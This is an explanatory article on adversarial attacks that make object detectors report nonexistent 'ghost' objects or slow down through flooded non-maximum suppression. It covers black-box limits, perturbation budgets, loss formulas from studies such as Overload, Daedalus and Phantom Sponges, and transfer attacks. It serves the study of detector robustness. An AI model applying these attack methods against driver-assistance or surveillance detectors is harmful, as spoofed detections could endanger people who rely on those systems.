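# Ghost-object attacks on black-box object detectors

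## Object detectors, ghost objects and black-box access

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry gives a class (such as "car" or "person"), a rectangular box around the object and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and cloud image services use object detectors.

A ghost object, which some papers call a phantom object, is one that a detector reports but that isn't in the image. Detectors sometimes make this mistake on unaltered images, but attackers can also cause it by changing an image's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker who can read the model's internals can create ghost objects in very large numbers. In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered 1,000 ordinary photographs and made a small detector propose over 20,000 nonexistent objects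 for each of more than 90% of them. An attacker who sees only the detector's final list of objects has far less to work with because of how the detector produces that list.

### From photograph to final list

This example uses a 640 by 640 pixel street photograph that shows a parked car, a cyclist and a dark shadow on a wall. The scores below are invented, but the steps and settings are real.

A neural network called the backbone first turns the pixels into features, grids of numbers that record textures and shapes at each position. A second part, the head, uses the features to output candidates, each a box with a class and a confidence. It outputs far more candidates than there are objects in the street. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, produces up to 25,200 for an image of this size. To get a candidate's confidence for a class, YOLOv5 multiplies the probability that the box contains any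 object ("objectness") by the probability of that class. If the shadow on the wall has an objectness of 0.6 and a 0.4 probability of being a person, the head outputs a person with confidence 0.24.

Then the filters set to work. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, trace their order in the code of Ultralytics, the company that publishes YOLOv5 and several of its successors:

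1. The confidence threshold discards every candidate below a set score. Ultralytics sets it at 0.25 by default, so the shadow drops out here, 0.01 short.
2. The code sorts the remaining candidates by confidence and keeps at most 30,000. This is the candidate cap, and YOLOv5 cannot reach it.
3. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates.
4. The output cap keeps at most 300 of the detections that are left.

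Detectors need the third step because, as *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) explains, they naturally put several overlapping boxes on each object. To decide whether two boxes are duplicates, NMS measures their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = shared area / (area of A + area of B − shared area)

Suppose two boxes on the parked car each measure 100 by 100 pixels, and the second sits 20 pixels to the right of the first. They share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels. Their IoU is therefore 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. If the second box sits 50 pixels to the right of the first instead, the IoU falls to 5,000 / 15,000, or 0.33.

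Non-maximum suppression is greedy. According to the description of Raster Vision's *non_max_suppression*, the function repeatedly picks the highest-scoring remaining box and deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than the IoU threshold. It is meant for boxes of a single class, so a "car" box does not delete a "bicycle" box. With Ultralytics' default threshold of 0.5, a car candidate with a score of 0.91 eliminates a neighbour with a score of 0.84 if their IoU is 0.67. A third candidate with a score of 0.55 survives if its IoU with the first is only 0.33, and the output then contains two cars where the street has one.

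The user receives only that list. It does not include the shadow at 0.24 or the duplicate car at 0.84, which are both unqualified objects, meaning candidates that the filters removed.

Detectors differ mainly in how they generate candidates. One-stage detectors (YOLOv5, SSD, RetinaNet, FCOS) predict boxes and classes over the whole feature grid in one pass. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first selects regions that may contain an object, then classifies and refines each one. By default, PyTorch's implementation of Faster R-CNN keeps up to 1,000 such regions, discards detections that score under 0.05, applies NMS at an IoU of 0.5 and returns at most 100 detections. A candidate that scores 0.24 would pass the 0.05 threshold, so whether a candidate is rejected depends on the settings as well as the model.

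The transformer-based detector DETR and its faster relative RT-DETR fill a fixed number of slots, called queries. They are trained to use one slot for each object, which makes NMS unnecessary. RT-DETR has 300 queries, so it can report at most 300 objects. YOLO models can now work without NMS too. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose default head doesn't use NMS and returns at most 300 detections, while an optional second head produces 8,400 candidates and runs NMS on them. Even without NMS, a user who sets a confidence threshold never sees the candidates below it.

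### Ghosts and other goals

*Overload* distinguishes at least four goals of attacks on detectors: producing ghost objects, hiding real objects, changing an object's label, and shifting its box, which matters in applications that need exact positions. Hiding attacks have worked in the physical world since at least 2018, when *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* used posters and stickers to keep YOLO v2 from detecting the target object at distances of up to 30 feet.

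*TOG* (2020) applies three of these attacks to one photograph of a person on a bicycle. The hiding attack makes the detector miss both the person and the bicycle. The relabelling attack leaves the boxes unchanged but gives them the wrong classes. The ghost attack, which the paper calls fabrication, makes the detector draw many imprecise boxes, all with high confidence.

Relabelling an object and creating a ghost object can look the same from outside the detector. If a detector reports a round advertisement as a stop sign, the attack may have changed the label of an object it had already detected, or created a ghost where it had detected nothing. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) points out that relabelling attacks raise the score of a wrong class on an object the detector has already found, so they cannot be applied directly to an image in which it has found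 nothing. An attacker who wants the detector to report a stop sign on an empty road therefore has to create a ghost object.

That attacker wants one ghost of a given class in a given place. Other attackers want as many ghosts as possible and do not care what they are. *DETOUR* (2026) makes a similar distinction for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the model's training rather than relying on the image alone. Targeted object generation produces a chosen class, while untargeted generation produces any class. Creating many ghosts of any kind is easier in that a ghost handbag in the sky is as useful as a ghost car on the road, but harder in that the attacker has to succeed dozens or thousands of times in the same image.

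A flood of ghost objects is usually meant as a latency attack, which tries to slow down the model or the system around it. NMS compares boxes with one another, so its work can grow faster than the number of candidates. Any program that tracks objects across video frames also has more objects to track. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) shows a street scene in which YOLO26 outputs 7 detections before the attack and 40 after it, with no visible change to the image.

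Studies count ghosts at different points in the pipeline, so their numbers may not be comparable. The 20,000 objects in *Overload* are candidates entering NMS, and a user with the default output cap would see at most 300 of them. Strictly speaking, a candidate is a ghost object only if it appears in the detector's final output, and an attacker without inside access can count only those.

### How much change, and what counts as success

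An attack that replaced the whole photograph with a picture of a crowd would produce plenty of detections and prove nothing. Most studies therefore set a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then for every colour value i

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Colour values run from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128; with ε = 32, it can change to anything from 88 to 152. *TrackFlood* uses 8, which it calls a standard budget. *Steal Now and Attack Later* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of ghost floods without inside access, uses budgets from 8 to 32. The limit applies to each value separately and does not restrict how many of the more than 1.2 million values in a 640 by 640 colour image can change.

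Other measures of image change do not convert neatly to a per-pixel limit. SlowTrack, an earlier attack on vehicle cameras, reports an average over the whole image, which *TrackFlood* warns is not directly comparable. These measures do not apply to posters and stickers, which change a small part of the scene as much as their designer likes.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that meet a study's definition of success, which varies considerably between studies. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) cites work on hiding objects in which success requires suppressing every box in the image. In *Steal Now and Attack Later*, an attack succeeds if it adds more than 20 objects. By that rule, the street scene that went from 7 detections to 40 is a success, but it would have been a failure at 27, as would adding a single convincing stop sign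 to an empty road. The rule also counts detections regardless of what they show, so a second box on a real car counts as much as a box on a car that does not exist. A success rate of 30% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget and the definition behind it.

### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights, candidates and gradients. The gradients show which way to change each pixel to raise a chosen score. The candidates may still be hard to reach. *TrackFlood* had to recover the raw scores from inside the detector, because standard programming interfaces return only the processed output. The recovered scores showed which candidates needed only a small increase, such as one at 0.24. Most work on floods assumes white-box access. All three attacks on object detectors in the table in *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche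 and colleagues, 2025) are white-box, although two also carry over to other models.

Black-box attackers can have different levels of access. At the highest level, the attacker sends images and receives boxes, labels and scores, which is what PyTorch returns for Faster R-CNN. Other services may leave out the scores. An attack that uses labels without scores is a hard-label attack, and in detection the attacker usually receives the boxes as well. Any attack that uses the target's outputs to choose the next image is a query attack.

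An attacker who cannot query the target at all has to work with a surrogate, a model that the attacker controls and uses in place of the target. In this transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image with full white-box access to the surrogate and hopes that it also works on the target. Surrogates are easy to obtain. *Steal Now and Attack Later* assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the target or its training data but can run private models at home and download public datasets.

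Some researchers call access grey-box when it falls between white-box and black-box, meaning the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its exact weights. An attacker can also get information from response times, even if the service returns no scores.

As the attacker adjusts the street photograph, the detector's internal confidence in the real car might fall from 0.91 to 0.85, while its confidence that the shadow on the wall is a person rises from 0.10 to 0.24, just below the threshold of 0.25.

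| Access to the target | Car, 0.91 to 0.85 | Shadow, 0.10 to 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | visible | visible |
| Black-box: boxes, labels, scores | visible | invisible |
| Black-box: boxes and labels | invisible | invisible |
| No queries | invisible | invisible |

The second row shows the difficulty with ghost-object attacks. An attacker who wants to hide the car can watch its score fall and learn which changes help. But an attacker who wants to create a ghost person gets the same output when the person's score is 0.10 as when it is 0.24, even though the image scoring 0.24 almost produces a detection.

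Some services show users more of the detector's output. Ultralytics' *Get Started* describes a hosted platform where users can lower the confidence threshold to 0.01 with a slider and see up to 1,000 results per image. At that setting, the shadow would appear in the list with its score unless NMS removed it. How much an attacker can learn from a black-box detector therefore depends partly on who controls the threshold.

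When the operator controls the filtering, the detector removes low-probability objects internally and the user never receives information about them, as Chen and colleagues describe in *Steal Now and Attack Later*. The attacker must then create a detection without any information from the output about the rejected candidates.

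## Analysis: what the detector's filters hide from an attacker

An attacker with white-box access does not have this difficulty, because they can read the scores of the rejected candidates. The white-box floods therefore give a good idea of how much those scores help an attacker.

### What full access gives

In *Overload*, Chen and colleagues reduce the creation of ghosts to one number that the attacker tries to make as large as possible, the summed confidence of all candidates:

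L(x) = Σᵢ F(confᵢ(x))

Here x is the image, and the sum runs over every candidate the head outputs, whether or not the detector would report it. For a candidate below the confidence threshold, conf is the objectness multiplied by the class probability, and once the candidate has passed the threshold, conf is the objectness alone. F can be any increasing function. The attacker computes the gradient of L, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases L, and repeats this many times while keeping every change within the perturbation budget. The formula has no term for the position or size of the boxes.

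The choice of F greatly affects how many candidates enter NMS. If F is the logarithm, its slope is 1/conf, which is 50 for a candidate at 0.02 and 2 for a candidate at 0.5, so the attack pushes hardest on the weakest candidates. If F is conf²/2, the slope equals conf, so the attack pushes hardest on candidates that are already strong. On the small model YOLOv5s, a median of 22,273 candidates entered NMS with the logarithm, compared with 6,934 with conf²/2. Chen and colleagues conclude that F should increase with confidence, but at a decreasing rate. A good flood therefore depends on the weakest candidates, which are the furthest from being visible.

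The basic attack tends to pile its ghosts into a few parts of the image. To spread them out, Chen and colleagues divide the image into a grid and give each cell a weight, a technique they call spatial attention:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + η Wᵢⱼ Δxᵢⱼ

The change to cell (i, j) is the gradient Δx multiplied by a step size η and the cell's weight W. The weight falls when a cell is already dense with objects or when the attack cannot produce any more there. In the street photograph, the attack would change the area around the parked car less and the empty road more. This weighting, called spatial attention, raised the median number of candidates from 22,273 to 24,000 for YOLOv5s and from 16,755 to 22,363 for the smaller YOLOv5n. Computing the weights requires only object counts, not gradients, so Chen and colleagues suggest the technique for black-box attacks too.

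Chen and colleagues timed the attack on a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for running models inside devices. With YOLOv5s, a median of 28 candidates entered NMS on the unaltered photographs, and processing took 16.4 milliseconds per image. After the attack, the medians were 24,000 candidates and 217.8 milliseconds, so about 95% of the model's 25,200 candidates passed the threshold. They sorted the original and altered images by processing time, so the medians before and after the attack may come from different photographs. The slowdown was smaller on more powerful hardware. When every image in a stream was altered, the average time per image rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds on the Jetson, but only from 16 to 54 on an A100, a data-centre processor.

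The objective suits the YOLO family, for which Chen and colleagues designed it. On YOLOv8, which outputs 8,400 candidates, the attack produced a median of 8,313 objects. On SSD it produced only about 300 to 1,000. SSD forces each candidate's class probabilities to add up to one, so raising one class's probability lowers the others. The altered images also failed on other models in the YOLOv5 family, so an attacker cannot just prepare them on a similar detector.

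Two earlier white-box floods paid more attention to the boxes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, set out to break NMS in YOLOv3, which outputs 10,647 candidates for an image of 416 by 416 pixels. For each candidate, their attack minimises

(conf − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

The first term pulls the confidence towards 1, which gets the candidate past the threshold. The second shrinks the box, which gets it past NMS. The two overlapping boxes on the parked car have centres 20 pixels apart. If the attack shrinks each box to 40 by 40 pixels, they share 800 of the 2,400 pixels they cover together, so their IoU falls from 0.67 to 0.33 and NMS keeps both.

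Wang and colleagues also tried minimising the IoU of every pair of boxes directly. That took 2,376 seconds per image instead of 1,337 and succeeded less often at high attack strengths. With the faster formula, up to 99.9% of the boxes YOLOv3 reported were false, counting surplus boxes on real objects.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, wanted one fixed pattern that an attacker could lay over every frame of a video. The main part of their loss adds up how far each rejected candidate falls short of the threshold:

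(1 / number of candidates) × Σ (0.25 − conf), summed over rejected candidates only

Two further terms shrink the boxes and preserve the detections of real objects. On driving images, YOLOv5s normally passed about 80 candidates to NMS. One version of the pattern raised this to 9,000, and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. A stronger version raised it to 19,200, but the detector found only 18% of them. The budgets for these patterns limit the total change across the image, so they can't be compared with per-pixel limits.

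*Overload* dropped the terms for box size and overlap, mainly because they are slow to compute. Chen and colleagues measured about 145 minutes for *Daedalus* to make ten images, and about three minutes for *Overload* to process a batch of 16. All three attacks rely on confidence scores that the detector's users never see, and the main term in *Phantom Sponges* uses only those scores.

### Why the count stays flat

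Suppose the car and the cyclist have left the street, and the detector reports nothing. Three of its candidates are the shadow on the wall at 0.22, a drainpipe at 0.10 and a patch of sky at 0.02. The attacker makes a small change to the pixels that happens to raise all three by 0.02. (These scores are again invented.)

| Candidate | Before | After | Reported at a threshold of 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
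| Shadow | 0.22 | 0.24 | no |
| Drainpipe | 0.10 | 0.12 | no |
| Patch of sky | 0.02 | 0.04 | no |
| Summed confidence | 0.34 | 0.40 | |
| Objects in the output | 0 | 0 | |

The white-box objective, with F left out for simplicity, rises by 0.06. The shortfall in *Phantom Sponges* drops by the same amount, from 0.41 to 0.35. From either number, the attacker would know to keep going in this direction.

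A black-box attacker has no gradient and usually estimates one from differences between outputs. For a direction of change u and a small step h, the estimate is

(f(x + h·u) − f(x)) / h

where f is whatever the attacker can measure. If f is the number of reported objects, the estimate here is (0 − 0) / h = 0. It would also be zero if the change had lowered all three scores by 0.02. The attacker therefore cannot tell progress from its opposite, and asking the detector again about changes of the same size does not help.

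In *Steal Now and Attack Later*, Chen and colleagues argue that gradient-based black-box algorithms are impractical because the number of objects is not differentiable. That is slightly too strong as a general argument, since a finite difference needs only an output that changes, not a derivative. A step that raised the shadow by 0.04 instead of 0.02 would take it to 0.26, and the count would jump from 0 to 1. An attacker could also average the count over many random changes, and that average can vary smoothly even though each count is a whole number.

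Random changes may rarely produce a ghost. Shapira and colleagues tested patterns of randomly coloured pixels as a baseline for their attack, and these failed to flood the detector and even reduced the time spent on non-maximum suppression (NMS). If only one random change in 500 created a ghost, the attacker would need about 500 queries on average to see the first one, and many more to find the best direction.

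Real images are also less tidy than this example. A few of the 25,200 candidates may well sit close to the threshold, and in a busy scene the count could change by one or two with every query. The attacker still learns very little from these changes. A rise from 7 to 8 shows that one candidate crossed the threshold, but not what happened to thousands of others, including the very weak ones that made the difference in the white-box attack. To create a flood, the attacker most needs to track those weak candidates.

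### Ghosts that NMS removes

NMS can still remove a candidate that passes the score threshold. Suppose the attacker has created a ghost person on the wall with a score of 0.30 and then creates another beside it with a score of 0.28. If the boxes have an IoU of 0.6 and the NMS threshold is 0.5, the detector still returns one person. If the new ghost had scored 0.33, it would have replaced the old one, and the attacker would have seen a single box move slightly.

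NMS can remove most of the candidates it receives. In the median row for YOLOv5s in *Overload*, it cut 24,000 candidates to 2,250 boxes, a reduction of more than 90%.

In Chen and colleagues' black-box experiments, ghosts clustered in certain regions instead of spreading evenly over the image, as they had expected. They suggest that both filters contributed. Where objects crowded together, the detector probably treated many of them as the same object and removed them, while regions that appeared empty may have contained objects whose confidence was too low to report.

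When a change adds nothing to the output, the new ghost may have been too weak, or strong enough but too close to another box. The attacker would need to strengthen the ghost in the first case and move or shrink it in the second, but the output is the same in both, so the attacker doesn't know which to try. A white-box attacker can inspect the candidate to find out.

### Hiding an object and fooling a classifier

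Other black-box attacks also work with limited outputs, so it is worth asking why ghosts should be special.

If the detector returns scores, an attack that hides the parked car is easier to guide than one that creates a ghost, because the attacker can watch the car's score fall until the car disappears from the output. A ghost's score appears only once the attack has succeeded. NMS complicates hiding the car slightly, because it keeps the duplicate box at 0.84 once the first box's score drops below that. But the attacker can then see the duplicate's score and work on lowering it.

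Scores help any query attack. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that an attack that sees scores gets much more information from each query than one that sees only labels. Yet attacks on image classifiers, which assign a label to the whole image, often succeed without scores. This looks like a counterexample, since a label changes as abruptly as a count.

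The people who developed those attacks met the same problem. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, point out that carrying a white-box method over directly would mean minimising a step function, which a gradient-based optimiser cannot do. Their solution was to measure something else, namely how far the attacker must go in a given direction before the label changes. For an original image x₀ and a direction θ of length one, this is

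g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the label of x₀ + λθ differs from the label of x₀

The result is an ordinary number that the attacker can compute from labels alone. For example, the attacker can start with a photograph that a classifier labels "cat", find a photograph of a dog, and blend the two. If the classifier labels the halfway blend "dog" and the blend a quarter of the way from the cat "cat", the label changes somewhere between those two blends. Ten halvings locate that point to within a thousandth of the original distance. The attacker then tries slightly different directions and keeps those that reach a wrong label at a shorter distance.

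*Sign-OPT* (2019) needs fewer queries because it uses only one to find out whether a small turn in direction would bring the boundary closer or push it away. It reports that the distance function is smooth in most tasks. The older Boundary Attack, which *DeltaBound Attack* (2022) credits as the first work on the hard-label setting, takes random steps along the boundary and rejects unsuitable ones. Methods that estimate the orientation of the boundary still typically need many queries, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026).

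These methods work because of two features of classification. First, a classifier always returns a label, so every query shows which side of the boundary the image is on. Second, the attacker can start from an image that already has a wrong label, however different it looks, and then reduce the difference. The dog photograph is far outside any reasonable perturbation budget, but the attacker can use it to locate the boundary.

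A detector's output can also answer a similar yes-or-no question, such as "is there a person on this wall?" At the start, the ghost attacker has no image for which the answer is yes. The answer is no for the unaltered street and for the thousands of slightly altered versions around it. If the attacker first pastes in a photograph of a real person, the answer becomes yes, and the attacker can measure the distance to the boundary. Chen and colleagues draw this parallel with hard-label attacks, and they begin their attack by inserting objects collected beforehand. The missing scores therefore make it hard to create a ghost object from an unaltered scene, but they do not rule out shrinking a visible object until people no longer notice it.

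A single distance is a rather poor guide for a flood. Suppose the attacker inserts 25 people and needs more than 20 extra detections. As the image fades back towards the original, the attack fails when the fifth person disappears, so the distance depends on that person and doesn't measure how secure the other 20 are. But a detector reports each of those 20 separately, with its location and often its score. A classifier offers nothing comparable, so a detector can be the more informative target once the attacker has visible ghosts.

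### The boxes the attacker sees and the ones that cost time

A latency attacker faces a further mismatch, because the number of visible boxes is not what mainly determines the running time. In *Overload*, Chen and colleagues estimate the time for NMS as

time = s (|C|² + |B||C|)

where |C| is the number of candidates entering NMS, |B| is the number of boxes leaving it, and s is a constant that depends on the system. The squared term comes from the way common GPU code works. It first computes the IoU of every pair of candidates and stores the results in a table with |C| rows and |C| columns, before it knows which boxes will survive.

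Take 1,000 candidates and 50 surviving boxes. Leaving out s, the cost is

1,000² + 50 × 1,000 = 1,050,000

With 100 surviving boxes, the total is 1,100,000, an increase of about 5%. With 2,000 candidates and the original 50 boxes, it is 4,100,000, about 3.9 times the original total. The black-box attacker can count the surviving boxes, B, but the total depends mostly on the number of candidates, C.

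Chen and colleagues' results for YOLOv5s show that B can be misleading. One altered image left 4,653 boxes after NMS and took 179.6 milliseconds, while the slowest image left 2,363 boxes and took 293.8 milliseconds. An attacker who chose between them by counting boxes would pick the faster one. With the default output cap, both images would return 300 boxes.

The formula is unreliable when there are few candidates. Chen and colleagues state that fixed overheads then dominate, so the time stays roughly constant until |C| passes a number that depends on the processor. Their fastest altered image had 4,098 candidates and took 18.7 milliseconds, about two milliseconds longer than an ordinary photograph. Scaling down from the slowest image, the formula would have predicted roughly ten milliseconds for NMS alone. The 1,000 candidates in the example above would therefore probably add no measurable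 time on the Jetson. The example is meant only to compare the two terms and doesn't predict how long a real detector would take.

They also tested the role of B by changing the IoU threshold. At a threshold of 0, NMS deletes a box for almost any overlap, and at 1 it deletes none. For YOLOv5s, the median row had 550 surviving boxes at a threshold of 0 and 24,381 at 1, but the time rose only from 200.0 to 245.4 milliseconds. For YOLOv5n, the median time rose from 52.1 to 139.2 milliseconds, even though fewer candidates entered NMS in the row at a threshold of 1. These rows may again come from different photographs, but the increase for YOLOv5n is a reason not to dismiss B.

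In other implementations, |B| has more effect on running time. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (Biton, Misra and colleagues, 2023) analyses the plain greedy procedure, which does not build a table of all pairs first. Its running time is proportional to |B||C|, with no separate squared term. For 1,000 candidates and 50 boxes, that means about 50,000 comparisons, and doubling either number doubles the comparisons. An attacker who increases the number of visible boxes on such a system also increases its running time.

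In the NMS procedure that Shapira and colleagues describe, the number of comparisons grows quadratically when no box suppresses another, although they call the complexity factorial. Each pass removes one box from the list, so the comparisons add up to |C|(|C| − 1)/2, or 499,500 for 1,000 candidates. Gu and colleagues also describe the complexity as roughly quadratic, and add that the actual running time depends on the filters before NMS, on whether the code handles classes separately and on how well it uses the hardware.

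Chen and colleagues recommend producing more surviving boxes only in black-box scenarios or when the number of candidates has reached its maximum. This is a compromise for a black-box attacker, who can see B, the number of surviving boxes, but can't use it to reliably measure how much work NMS has done. Every extra box in the output is still a ghost that other software must deal with.

### How much still leaks out

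All of this assumes that the output contains no trace of the rejected candidates. How well this assumption holds depends on the detector and the service that provides access to it.

The scores of visible objects probably help the attacker least. The car's confidence may change when the attacker alters the wall, but no general rule links that change to the confidence of the shadow. Scores can be linked within a single candidate. SSD makes class probabilities add up to one, so a visible "car" whose score drops must have lost probability to another class or the background. That could help an attacker change the car's label, but it gives no information about a separate candidate on an empty stretch of road.

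A ghost that has already appeared is more useful to the attacker. If it scores 0.60 and the threshold is 0.25, the attacker can try to make its pixels less conspicuous and watch how far the score falls. Hiding attacks get the same kind of feedback, except that here the attacker wants to keep the score above the threshold. The score still doesn't show where the next ghost could appear.

A low reporting threshold has a much larger effect on what the attacker can see. In the three-candidate example, the default threshold of 0.05 in PyTorch's Faster R-CNN would make both the shadow and the drainpipe visible, and their summed confidence would rise from 0.32 to 0.36. The attacker would see two thirds of the 0.06 increase in the white-box objective. At 0.01, the lowest setting on Ultralytics' hosted platform, all three candidates would be visible and the attacker would see the full increase. NMS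 and the output cap could still remove some of them, but the finite difference would no longer be zero.

This matters when the detector and the application use different thresholds. An operator might run a detector that returns every detection with confidence above 0.05, and a separate program that ignores anything below 0.5. An attacker who can query the detector directly could then track a ghost object's confidence as it rises from 0.05, before the program reacts to it. The flat-count argument is strongest when the attacker sees only the detections the application accepts.

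Response time can reveal candidates that passed the threshold but were removed by NMS, since they add work without adding boxes. The signal is noisy because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a black-box attacker cannot easily tell whether a slow response comes from the altered image or from the state of the machine. Response time also doesn't show how close the shadow on the wall is to the threshold while its score is below it. Biton and colleagues note that NMS takes negligible time when the detector finds nothing, so a shadow scoring 0.24 takes as long to process as one scoring 0.10.

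## Transfer experiments: perturbations computed on other models

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses scores from a surrogate model in place of those the target doesn't return. For example, an attacker who alters the street photograph using YOLOv5s can see the score for the shadow on the wall rise from 0.10 to 0.24 and continue in the same direction. The target receives only the finished image, so it doesn't matter that its output would have stayed the same during the intermediate steps.

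Success then depends on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose the attacker raises the shadow's person score to 0.60 on the surrogate (again an invented score). A target with similar features might score the same pixels at 0.35 and report a ghost person. If the target's features differ, it might score them at 0.12 and return only the usual detections for the street, so the attacker couldn't tell how close the attempt came.

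### Ghost floods

Chen and colleagues describe transfer as common among image classifiers, but in an appendix to *Overload* they report none for ghost floods between YOLOv5 models. Transfer should have been easy there, because the five sizes of YOLOv5 share an architecture and differ only in depth and width. But the appendix gives no counts, so the other models may have produced no ghosts or a few dozen. A few dozen would look like failure beside 24,000 candidates, but could count as success in *Steal Now and Attack Later*, which requires more than 20 extra objects.

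Chen and colleagues offer the feature pyramid as "one possible reason" that perturbations computed on one model fail on another. This part of a detector merges coarse feature grids, which suit large objects, with fine ones, which suit small objects. They suggest that the merging makes the models' features diverge. They did not test this, and the pyramid cannot be a general barrier to transfer, because RetinaNet also has one and relabelling attacks computed on other detectors fool it. A pyramid might still make floods in particular harder to transfer, since they need ghosts of many sizes at once.

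Chen and colleagues then computed the attack on two models together, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5s. At each step, such an ensemble attack takes its gradient either from one of the models or from the average over all of them. With the resulting images, a median of 22,755 candidates entered NMS on YOLOv5s and 14,796 on YOLOv3, compared with 28 and 49 for the unaltered photographs. On YOLOv5s, the count was only slightly below the 24,000 that the attack reached when computed on that model alone, but the median time fell from 217.8 to 132.7 milliseconds.

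The attack used both models to compute these images, so it was white-box for each. The experiment shows that one image can flood two known detectors with ghost objects, but it does not show what would happen with a third. Chen and colleagues call for more work on the ensemble's transferability.

*Daedalus* uses "transferable" in the same ambiguous way. Wang and colleagues propose using an ensemble of substitute models to make images that attack several detectors, and say that this makes the images transferable and usable in black-box scenarios. But an image that fools every model in the ensemble is useful against an unknown target only if the target behaves like one of those models. Wang and colleagues also applied their attack to RetinaNet. This extends the method to a second architecture, which is easier than making an image computed on YOLOv3 work on RetinaNet.

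Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list two latency attacks as transferring to other models. These attacks help a black-box attacker only if those models were not used to compute the attack images.

### Relabelling and hiding

Attacks with other goals do fool detectors that were not used to compute them. Four studies by Zikui Cai, M. Salman Asif and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, measured how often this happens. All four took their detectors from one public collection, MMDetection, whose models were trained on the same COCO photographs. That probably makes transfer easier than against a company's private model.

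Two of the studies build directly on *TOG*, or on a close relative of its method. Training normally adjusts a detector's weights until its output matches a list of the objects in the image. *TOG* leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels until the output matches a list that the attacker has written:

δ ← δ − s · sign(∇L(x + δ, O′))

Here δ is the change to image x, s is the step size, L is the detector's training loss and O′ is the attacker's list of classes, boxes and confidences. The attacker edits one line of the list to turn a bird into a table, or adds a line to create a ghost chair on an empty floor. Ghosts are therefore as easy to target as relabelling, although ghost attacks may succeed less often.

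In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a detector's classification of an object depends partly on the object's surroundings, so a bird is easier to pass off as a table when chairs are nearby. Their attack relabels other objects in the photograph as chairs and, if it needs more of these "helper objects", tries to insert phantom ones. It chooses the helpers' classes based on how often classes appear together in a large set of photographs, and the phantom objects' sizes and positions based on typical sizes and distances.

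The attacker computes the perturbed image using Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 and sends it to the target. If the target does not report a table where the bird is, the attacker adds a helper object and tries again, using two to six queries. The attacker uses the target's answers only to decide when to stop.

Cai and colleagues tested this on 500 photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, each with two to six objects, and on six unseen detectors: RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor, DETR and Deformable DETR. An attack succeeded if the detector output the wanted class in a box whose IoU with the original object exceeded 0.3. With a budget of 10, the attack with helpers had an average success rate of 29.2% across the six detectors, compared with 17.6% for a *TOG*-based attack that changed only that object. With a budget of 30, the averages were 51.0% and 34.5%. The attack with helpers succeeded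 less often on photographs from COCO, averaging 17.6% at a budget of 10.

Reasoning about context explains only a small part of the gain. When Cai and colleagues gave the helpers random labels and positions, the VOC average at a budget of 10 was still 26.7%. Some of the improvement may come from the attack getting another try with each new helper.

In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) gave the attacker one attempt and no feedback from the target. The target also checks whether the classes it reports have appeared together in its training photographs, so a boat beside a stop sign would reveal the attack. The attacker therefore tries to make the target report a set of classes that passes the check, such as a person, a boat and water. To choose between possible sets, the attacker uses a table, prepared in advance, of how often the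 surrogate can be made to mistake each class for each other class.

With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and a budget of 10, the attack fooled the surrogate in 70.6% of cases and three unseen detectors in 23.2% to 28.2%. At a budget of 20, it fooled the unseen detectors in 44.0% to 53.4% of cases. Raising the budget to 50 added relatively little. An attacker who changed the labels step by step and checked the target's output after each attempt needed three queries to beat the zero-query attack at a budget of 20.

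The choice of surrogate also mattered. At the same budget, images computed on Libra R-CNN fooled RetinaNet only 27.2% of the time, compared with 44.0% for images computed on Faster R-CNN. Yet the attack was almost equally successful on the surrogates themselves, at 86.2% and 88.2%. A transfer attacker therefore learns little about success on the target by measuring success on the surrogate. Cai and colleagues' attacker also knows the target's data distribution and uses the same context model, which they say is rarely the case in practice.

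### When a second surrogate helps

Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, found that adding a second surrogate can make an attack less likely to fool an unseen detector. YOLOv3's training loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so an attack that simply adds the two losses mostly targets YOLOv3. With a budget of 10, the combined attack fooled YOLOv3 in 91.5% of cases, Faster R-CNN in 27.9% and the unseen RetinaNet in 11.6%. With Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate, the rate on RetinaNet was 31.3%.

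Their remedy is to give each of the N surrogates a weight that cancels the size of its loss:

αᵢ = (L₁ + … + L_N) / (N · Lᵢ)

If YOLOv3's loss is 60 and Faster R-CNN's is 1, YOLOv3's weight is 61 / 120, or about 0.51, and Faster R-CNN's is 61 / 2 = 30.5. Each weighted loss is then 30.5, so neither model dominates at the start of the attack.

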